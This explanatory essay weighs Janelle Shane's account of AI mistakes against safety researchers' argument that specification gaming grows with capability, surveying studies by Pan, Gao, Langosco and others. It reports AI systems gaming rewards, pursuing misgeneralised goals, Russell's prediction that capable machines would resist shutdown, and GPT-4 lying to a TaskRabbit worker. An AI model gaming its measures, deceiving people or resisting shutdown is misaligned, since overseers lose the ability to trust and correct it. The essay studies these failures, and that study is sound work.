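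Readers also need to know how many of a model's mistakes they would notice. Shane worries that coherent text leads people to trust answers they should check, such as advice on what is poisonous to dogs. Suppose an old model gets 300 out of 1,000 answers wrong, but the errors are so silly that readers catch 95% of them and miss 15. If a newer model gets only 30 wrong, but the errors are plausible enough that readers catch only half, they still miss 15. The newer model makes a tenth as many errors, but its readers are no safer. They may be less safe if its fluency persuades them to ask riskier questions, such as which mushrooms they can eat. Shane said people were already selling AI-generated mushroom-hunting guides that contained dangerous advice, something she had not predicted.

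Shane concluded from this that generative AI is a poor choice for anything where the correct answer matters. That is too broad, and her rule works better for answers that nobody is going to check. The correct answer matters a great deal in mathematics, but a computer can check a proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In the same interview, Shane praised drug researchers who work in a similar way, using AI to suggest promising combinations and then testing them in the laboratory.

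In 2019, she told Gizmodo that an AI solves the wrong problem because it isn't smart enough to understand the request. That explanation also probably no longer accounts for all of AI's mistakes, since by 2026 some models could correctly describe what their users wanted and still do something else.

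## The argument that gaming grows with ability

Shane said in her TED talk that AI will not rebel against people. The danger, she said, is that it is "going to do exactly what we ask it to do" (Amara transcript). Five years earlier, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, Russell (2014) had compared AI to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Quanta Magazine used wording similar to Shane's in the headline of a 2020 article about Russell's work, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*.

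Shane's explanation implies that smarter systems should go wrong less often, but Russell thinks they will pursue a faulty objective more thoroughly, with worse results.

Safety researchers have made this argument in several places, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who left superintelligent machines out of it and wrote about ordinary accidents. Combined with Russell's writings and the 2020 post by Krakovna's group, it runs roughly as follows:

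1. The measures that people give AI systems capture what they want only imperfectly.
2. A better search finds more of the places where the measure and the intended goal come apart.
3. When a system can act in the real world, those gaps cause real damage, some of it irreversible.
4. Therefore, unless people get better at specifying goals as fast as systems get better at pursuing them, specification gaming will become more common and more harmful.

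### What a measure leaves out

Russell wrote in 2014 that when a system's objective depends on only a few of the many variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. This happens because variables usually compete for something, such as time, money or space. Omitting a variable from the objective can therefore matter a lot if people care about it.

In an invented example, a program can assign up to 100 hours of a hospital's cleaning time each day. Patients need both the wards and the kitchens to be clean, but inspectors score only the wards. The benefit in each place is the square root of the hours spent there, so the first few hours do the most good.

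| Hours on wards | Hours in kitchens | Inspectors' score | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The program starts at the first row. While it has unused hours, raising the score also helps the patients. After that, every extra hour on the wards is taken from the kitchens. A mediocre program that stopped at the second or third row would have helped the hospital. The best possible program leaves the kitchens uncleaned and the patients slightly worse off than at the start.

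The hospital could easily add kitchens to the score, but Russell argues that the score would still leave something out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which summarizes the case he made in *Human Compatible*, he writes that people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, gave Quanta Magazine the example of a self-driving car. Most people would say that it should avoid collisions, but a car that gives too much weight to avoiding them brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

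Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an office. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the office contains many other things the robot could break. The robot also observes the office only through its cameras, so the designer may have to reward it for seeing no mess, and it can earn that reward by blocking its cameras.

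In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that imperfect measures nearly always leave room for gaming. They call a measure unhackable if raising an agent's expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. When an agent can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every behaviour the same value.

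The reason is roughly geometrical. All possible behaviours can be pictured as points on a map, with each reward rising steadily in one direction. If the measure rises towards the north and the true reward towards the north-east, moving two steps west and one step north raises the measure but lowers the true reward, while moving due north raises both. The theorem proves that a bad route exists, but a search might never take it. In the hospital example, the program took the bad route only after it had run out of spare hours.

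### Why a better search should find more gaps

Krakovna and colleagues argue that if the specification contains even a slight mistake, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that the designer didn't intend. A poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

If one random design in a million exploits a loophole, a search that tries a thousand designs has a 0.1% chance of finding it. A search that tries a million has a 63% chance, and one that tries ten million is almost certain to succeed. Real training follows improvements in the score instead of picking designs at random, so it may find the loophole much sooner or never find it.

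The number of loopholes may grow too. Amodei and colleagues compare agents to computer programs, which tend to have more bugs as they become more complex. A more complex agent has more strategies available, so at least one of them is more likely to exploit the reward. They mention that a player can, in principle, run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario.

A new loophole may be good news for a researcher testing how well her algorithm searches, but it is a failure for anyone who wants the task done. If Krakovna and colleagues are right, such failures will become more common as algorithms improve. They conclude that researchers' ability to specify tasks must keep up with agents' ability to find new solutions.

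Better search also finds better honest solutions, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, so it does harm only if some loophole scores higher than all of them. Gaming also doesn't require much ability, since Sims's algorithm did it in 1994. The argument is that gaming tends to grow with ability, which is consistent with some simple systems cheating and some capable ones not cheating.

### Outside the laboratory

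Amodei and colleagues write that a system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, because a person can ignore them, while one that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot correct in time. In the part of his Edge comment reprinted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell imagined a highly capable decision maker connected to the internet and most of the world's infrastructure, and wrote that it could have an irreversible impact on humanity.

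In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly would be enough for a catastrophe. The machine would not have to become conscious or develop its own goals. He adds that someone who gets three wishes from a genie always uses the third to undo the first two.

Russell also expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it achieve the objective. Stories about falling towers aren't evidence for this prediction, and the four steps above don't depend on it.

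Krakovna and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their examples are amusing but irrelevant to the real world. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They answer that a simulator bug is just one kind of false assumption, and predict that designers will make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

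They also describe a way of gaming that needs no bug. A system that gives traffic directions could satisfy its users by finding good routes, or by nudging them to choose destinations that are easier to reach. Russell believes social media algorithms already do something similar by making people's clicks more predictable. According to Quanta Magazine, one researcher said YouTube led her from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. Her experience fits Russell's point about extremes, but we can't tell from one person's experience how often this happens.

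### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the second step of the argument directly in four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a true reward and at least one faulty version, making nine faulty rewards in all. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. To vary the agents' ability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

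In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size.

| Kind of fault | Example | Cases | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

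In the speed example, cars on a slip road have to join a highway. Agents with small networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the slip road. In an invented example with 20 cars on the highway and one waiting to join, if merging brings all 21 cars to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If the new car never moves and the other 20 travel at 30, the average is 28.6.

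Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions and warn that they come with little notice. A designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen cars merge politely. The researchers also tested several automatic detectors, which compared each new agent with a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

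They also varied kinds of ability other than size. In a version of Riverraid with too small a penalty for jerky flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward in traffic, while the faulty reward stayed about the same.

A designer could not have prevented the gaming just by checking that the faulty reward correlated with the true one. In most cases the two had a strong positive correlation, and gaming happened anyway. The correlation was negative only in the average-speed task.

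The five cases are weaker evidence than they first appear, because three are about traffic and the other two are debatable. In the epidemic case, the larger agent tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average, which many health officials would welcome. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward included political cost, and people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection.

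In the diabetes task, the larger agent did better at preventing dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the larger agent's treatment costs more if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevents. They found that it did cost more. A patient who could afford the treatment might still prefer it.

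Larger networks did no harm in the remaining four cases, but longer training did harm in one of them, the Riverraid task with too small a penalty for jerky flying. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and earned more of the true reward, points in the game. Some agents, though, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. Because the researchers designed the faults themselves, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often an ordinary designer's reward would go wrong.

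### A true score that rises and then falls

Companies train language models partly on people's opinions of the models' answers. Collecting those opinions is slow and expensive, so a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and the language model trains on its scores. The reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined what happens when a language model is trained heavily to maximize those scores.

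To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce those labels. Next they optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller reward models. Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model generates n answers and researchers keep the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

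With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitator's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve. In these formulas, R is the true score and d is how far the optimised model has moved from the original. (More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

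best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how strongly the imitator's errors drag them down later. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
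| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, and its height is α²/4β, which is 1. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result on average than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000.

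One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the imitator picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored much higher than the sponge with the imitator and much lower with the model that stood in for people. With 30,000, it picked a pothole. The stand-in scored that even higher than the sponge, but the stand-in's scores, which the experiment treated as the truth, were also only a model's output. The curve appears when scores are averaged over many questions, and single questions don't follow it neatly.

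Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. In the example, reducing β to 0.2 would raise the peak from 1 to 1.25. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of data. The effect of reward-model size matters for the argument because progress in AI can improve the measure as well as the system that exploits it.

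The result for larger language models fits poorly with the safety researchers' argument. Gao and colleagues compared a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, expecting the larger one to exploit the reward model faster. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller model's, and the gap between its true score and the reward model's score was also almost the same.

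So gaming increased with the amount of optimisation, but the bigger model did not game more. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which again suggests that a weaker model can game its goal more than a stronger one.

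*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites both Pan's and Gao's experiments for the claim that reward hacking "grows as optimization pushes harder against an imperfect proxy". That fairly summarizes Gao's result. The broader claim that gaming grows with ability went beyond the evidence from language models in 2022, though Pan's results with larger networks support it in some tasks.

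### Designers fixed the loopholes

According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. The narrower argument that gaming grows with ability does face reasonable objections. One, drawn from the stories themselves, is that gaming looks like an ordinary stage in engineering if people can repair a bad objective once they see what it produces. Sims stopped his towers from scoring, Cheney's group stopped the vibrating robots, and Ofria eventually got control of his digital organisms.

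Amodei and colleagues largely accept that gaming by the simple systems of their time could be fixed with little harm. When an algorithm that places advertisements goes wrong, its owners can replace it and lose only some revenue. But they expect repairs to become harder as rewards get more complicated and agents act over longer periods, and they note that gaming can go unnoticed inside a larger system. They also reject the idea that each case merely shows an incompetent designer, because causes such as imperfect sensors affect good designers too.

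Repairs can be slow even in a simulation. Krcah's first fix led to a new trick, and Punch's physicists gave up after their second failure. Someone also has to notice the problem. Amodei and colleagues suggest leaving a few deliberate loopholes as trip wires and stopping any agent that uses one, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wires and exploit a different loophole.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeated repairs to a reward model might help. If developers collect fresh human judgements and train a new reward model k times along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, βd ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same improvement, so going from two rounds to four helps as much as going from one to two. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.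 That may not hold if the language model is getting more capable.

The objection therefore succeeds against the view that a faulty objective leads straight to disaster. It is much weaker if the first serious failure is itself the disaster, because then there is no chance to learn from it.

### Toy simulations

Another objection is that failures in simulated block worlds and video games prove little about other systems. A simulator lets an agent fail millions of times without doing any damage, and its physics contains mistakes that no real robot could exploit. Both make gaming a goal easier than it would be for a system in a factory.

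Gao's experiments partly answer this, because they used the same kind of language model and training as InstructGPT, OpenAI's system for following people's instructions. In other experiments of that kind, the researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. This is gaming in a realistic setting that doesn't depend on a physics bug, though it is hardly dangerous. The controlled tests support the second step of the argument under some conditions. They don't test the third, because they didn't affect anyone's daily life.

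### Would a literal-minded system get the job?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the third step. They argue that a system has to perform well in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones, and that a system that takes commands too literally would fail that test. They imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

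Narayanan and Kapoor mention the boat that circled the lagoon and agree that training an agent to maximise a single objective over a long period invites this behaviour. But they expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world, where an agent that never finished its task would not find a buyer.

This is a strong reply to stories in which a machine suddenly ruins the world through a misunderstanding. It works because when a machine steals a box of paperclips, the victim complains. The filter is weaker if the people who decide whether to keep a system judge it by the same measure it was trained on. YouTube's algorithm increased viewing time, as the company wanted, so it did not fail its early tests. The complaints came from outside the company, after billions of people were using it. The hospital in the earlier example would likewise keep the program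 that never cleans the kitchens, at least until patients fell ill.

Tests also miss failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay shows. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late for a prediction. This was a shortcut and not gaming, but it got past the kind of check that is supposed to catch literal-minded systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers evidently hadn't expected. They point out that this did little harm, and they take the sepsis tool as a reason for hospitals to adopt complex models slowly.

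The sudden shifts in behaviour that Pan reported also make earlier tests less reliable. An agent that merges smoothly into traffic earns trust, but its larger successor may stop on the slip road. An organisation would have to retest every new version under conditions close enough to the real job to bring out the new behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that careful organisations already do this. They also want the main defences to lie outside the AI system, in secure infrastructure and human control over important decisions, so that a failed test would not be fatal.

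Their objection concerns systems that misread what people want. The safety argument doesn't depend on misreading, because training on a faulty measure can reward the wrong behaviour even in a system that understands the request. This had happened with some models by 2026.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Narayanan and Kapoor call for research on designs less prone to gaming, and Russell has proposed one that would replace fixed objectives with a single aim, to satisfy human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

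Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will refuse whenever the value is negative, which is 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the room is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Russell and his collaborators proved that a machine like Robbie will generally let Harriet decide unless it is certain what she would do.

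A more capable Robbie would be better at working out what Harriet likes, so greater ability should reduce the problem for this design. But the result assumes that Robbie already cares only about what is good for Harriet. Harriet's choices are also imperfect evidence of her preferences. Russell himself lists irrational and changing human behaviour among the main obstacles.

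## What a single story can and cannot show

Shane and the safety researchers disagree about what happens as AI gets smarter, and "smart" can mean at least three things. Being smarter would help Robbie serve Harriet better, but it would probably only help the boat-racing agent circle its lagoon more efficiently.

Calling a system "intelligent" can mean that it is skilled at achieving its stated objective, that it knows what people intended, or that it is motivated, which here means only that this knowledge affects what it does. People who are good at a job usually know what the job is for and care at least a little about doing it properly, so in everyday talk one word is enough. A machine can have the skill without the knowledge or the motivation.

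| Example | Skill at the stated objective | Knowledge of the intended goal | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Char-rnn's banana salad with no bananas | Middling: right format, wrong ingredients | None | No knowledge to act on |
| Network that detects grass instead of sheep | High on familiar photographs, very low on unusual ones | None | No knowledge to act on |
| Sims's falling tower | Very high | None | No knowledge to act on |

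Shane calls the tower stupid because the AI that built it lacked knowledge, and the safety researchers find it worrying because the AI was skilled. Both describe it correctly. They disagree about what will motivate future AI, and the tower provides no evidence about that. Shane's team at the carpet-crossing contest knew what a race was and built a tower anyway, but they were people, so their choice doesn't show what an AI with that knowledge would do.

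### Knowing what someone wants

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner, who is in a wheelchair, wants to get her mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so she shows it a photograph of her mother and sets it to favour futures in which her mother is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her mother's body high into the air.

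The wish in Yudkowsky's story is to increase a mother's distance from the centre of a burning building, which is the same sort of formula as Sims's average ground speed. If the wishing machine's owner rules out explosions, her mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." That is too strong for systems with little power, which he puts in a separate class. Sims, for example, stopped his towers from scoring without programming any morality into the computer.

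The device also has a Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which the owner presses the button. As she reaches for it, a burning beam falls on her. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, but this detail suggests that if it could predict exactly what would upset her and still scored futures by distance, it could use the prediction to keep her away from the button.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as a claim that superintelligent machines would not understand human values. He said the essay is about what such a machine would have to want, not what it could understand.

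Some critics reply that a machine too confused to know that nobody wants their mother blown up is too confused to be dangerous, and that if it does know, its makers can just tell it to do what they mean. They assume that skill requires knowing what people intend, which Sims's towers show is false for simple tasks, though it may well be true for complicated ones. They also overlook that the makers have to choose an objective before the system understands anything, and that this choice shapes what the system later does with its understanding. The system might eventually work out that its makers chose badly, but the discovery would not by itself change what it pursues.

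Language models have made this debate less abstract, since people can now instruct them in plain English. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 forum post, discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should change their minds because GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. The post distinguishes an AI that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or say nothing, from one that people can use to find out how good any outcome would be.

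If people can get honest ratings of that kind, they can train other systems on them, so better understanding would help even if it did not improve motivation. This supports Shane's view. But those systems could game the ratings, as they could any other measure. In the experiments by Gao's group, optimising hard against a model that imitated people's preferences eventually made the answers worse.

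### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows that a system can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

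Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions. It was not specification gaming, because an agent that misses the coin scores zero, whereas Sims's towers scored very highly on his formula. The reward was correct, but going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same points in training.

This failure resembles the grass shortcut, but when a network mislabels a photograph, it is hard to tell whether it is bad at finding sheep or good at finding something else. The difference is easier to see in a game, where researchers can watch the agent jump over obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

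The coin had almost no influence on the agent's route. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that ignores the coin still gets it 55.5% of the time by running into it accidentally. The normally trained agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often, and even that advantage may have come from being better at staying alive.

It isn't clear that the agent had just one wrong goal. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how many points were coming. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic still gave the highest value to standing just in front of it, but the actor, which had learned to go right, ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

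Another of their agents earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth fetching another key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. Someone who saw only this last behavior would probably think the agent was stupid, but it was very good at finding keys.

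More skill doesn't necessarily help in such cases. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans ahead using a biased estimate of what earns reward. If it gets better at predicting the effects of its actions, it will plan more competently for the wrong goal.

The CoinRun failure was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But somebody first had to realise that the coin's position mattered, and the original levels already varied a great deal in other ways.

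Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to do almost unlimited harm, while the only risk from incompetence is accidents. This seems to understate the danger of accidents, given the crashes in Williston and Tempe.

### From a bad result to a missing ability

The agent that ran past the coin was able to reach coins, as it had shown throughout its training. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against inferring a missing ability from a bad result. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies, for example, drop their favourite toys, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know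 that things fall, and may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands very well.

Firestone gives similar examples from image recognition. When a picture showed a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people called it a cat, but many networks called it an elephant. Some researchers took this as evidence of a deep difference between human and machine vision. Another group then trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the right answer, and these networks learned to use shape, which the earlier training had never required.

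In some of the funny stories, too, the search could produce what people wanted, and the bad results came from an easier way to score. Once falling over no longer scored well, Sims's algorithm bred creatures that walked. Lehman and colleagues describe a video game, NERO, in which players put up walls to teach evolving robots to go round obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls. After the developers fixed the bug that allowed this, the robots walked round them.

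Some failures do reveal a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract that can produce speech. He draws a similar conclusion about nine image networks that could barely tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million.

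Good results can also mislead. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, whose experiment is in Lehman's collection, evolved simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Some of the best had networks that didn't use most of their sensory inputs, including those for food. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an animal only had to do the opposite of what had last worked. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought these animals had learned which foods were poisonous.

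Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that people usually apply this distinction to language models only to explain away good results. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, included a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

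Neither a silly answer nor a high score is enough to show how much a system understands, so a reader who laughs at one or is alarmed by the other should ask what else could have caused it.

### How far a story should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much a story should count. Take two explanations of specification gaming:

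- Hypothesis A: gaming comes from not understanding what people want, and will fade as systems come to understand it.
- Hypothesis B: gaming comes from optimising a faulty measure, and will persist in systems that understand perfectly well.

The odds of B against A are the probability of B divided by the probability of A. The updated odds equal the original odds times the probability of the evidence if B is true, divided by its probability if A is true.

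All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose an evolved creature games its fitness function. The chance of this might be 95% if B is true and 90% if A is true, because A also predicts gaming by a creature that understands nothing. Seeing it happen would then raise the odds on B by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06.

Suppose a system correctly states what its user wants and then does something else that scores higher. The chance of this might be 50% if B is true, because even a faulty measure doesn't always lead to gaming, and 5% if A is true. Seeing it would then raise the odds of B over A by a factor of 10.

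| Probability of B at the start | After the creature games | After the system that understands games |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 98.9% |

Two people who start at 10% and 90% can therefore hear the story of the tower, agree on every detail, and still disagree almost as much as before. Each may even feel that the story supports their view, because it is what they expected.

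More stories of the same kind don't help much once people know that a search with no understanding will take the highest score it can find. Multiplying the odds by 95/90 sixty times, once for each entry in a list like Krakovna's, would raise a starting belief of 50% to 96%, but that calculation wrongly treats the stories as independent evidence.

The 5% figure is also open to question, because a system might state the goal correctly when asked and then lose track of it halfway through a long task. Such a slip would be consistent with A. If the chance under A were 30% instead of 5%, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.7, and a reader who started at 50% would end at 62.5%. Researchers can strengthen the evidence by repeating the task, reminding the system of the goal, and checking whether its errors tend to raise its score.

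Good behaviour is evidence too. If a system understands the request and does the job properly despite having a profitable loophole available, the probability of B falls from 50% to about 34%, because on the same figures the chance of this is 95% if A is true and 50% if B is true. Without a loophole, good behaviour would have been likely either way and would have shown almost nothing.

### What a collection of surprises leaves out

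A single case can refute the claim that something never happens. To find out how often it happens, researchers also need to count the times it didn't. If sixty stories came from a thousand experiments, 6% of the experiments produced a failure worth retelling, but if they came from a million, only 0.006% did. Nobody knows how many experiments the stories came from in Krakovna's list or in the collection by Lehman's group, who picked the most striking of the stories people sent in.

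Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, since they know the field and researchers usually leave such failures out of their papers. But they also suggest that future work could survey researchers about how often they are surprised, and their conclusion needs that kind of evidence.

Research on talking apes once went wrong in a similar way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes how a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". This became famous evidence that apes could combine words. But her trainers wrote down the feats that impressed them and never worked out how often a suitable pair of signs would turn up by chance.

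Herb Terrace, who ran the project with Nim, recorded and counted every interaction, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a sixteen-sign string of repeated demands for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues compare such signing to reward hacking, because the apes may have learned to keep signing until the treat arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise the use of anecdotes in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They mention a well-known story in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability,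 what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. The TaskRabbit story shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

Collections can also give a false idea of what gaming looks like. Imagine 200 experiments in which a system games its goal. In 100 the result is absurd, as with the towers, and in the other 100 it looks like a success. If researchers notice 90 of the absurd cases and 10 of the plausible ones, then 90% of the cases they can report will be absurd, though the true share is half. Readers will conclude that gaming is easy to spot. The plausible cases are the most likely to do damage, because people go on using the system.

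### Why the stories are funny

Lehman and colleagues mention that researchers used to tell these anecdotes as comic relief during talks. The audience knew what the experimenter had wanted and could immediately see that the creature was doing something else. Nobody got hurt, and the experimenter could change the formula and try again the next day.

These failures are funny mostly because of their setting. The Outcome Pump maximises a badly chosen distance much as the towers maximised a badly chosen speed, but nobody laughs at the woman whose mother dies. Laughter is good evidence that a failure was obvious and did no harm. It doesn't show whether the same kind of search would be harmless in a hospital.

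A single story also encourages an unfair comparison. Firestone suggests that people who scoff at the mistakes of animals and machines may be imagining human beings at their best. But people also chase bad measures, as Goodhart's law describes, and many of them know what the measure was for.

### Which claims are compatible

Most of what the two sides believe can be true at once. Shane is right that the systems in her stories did not understand what people wanted, and that people trust such systems too much. The safety researchers are right that those systems maximised their scores well, and that a better search can find loopholes a weaker one would miss. A bank's loan program could have both problems if it relied on a shortcut in its data and was trained on a badly chosen target.

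Shane and the safety researchers agree that machines follow instructions literally and take the easiest route. The safety researchers can also accept that nearly all the failures on their lists were harmless and that engineers fixed many of them.

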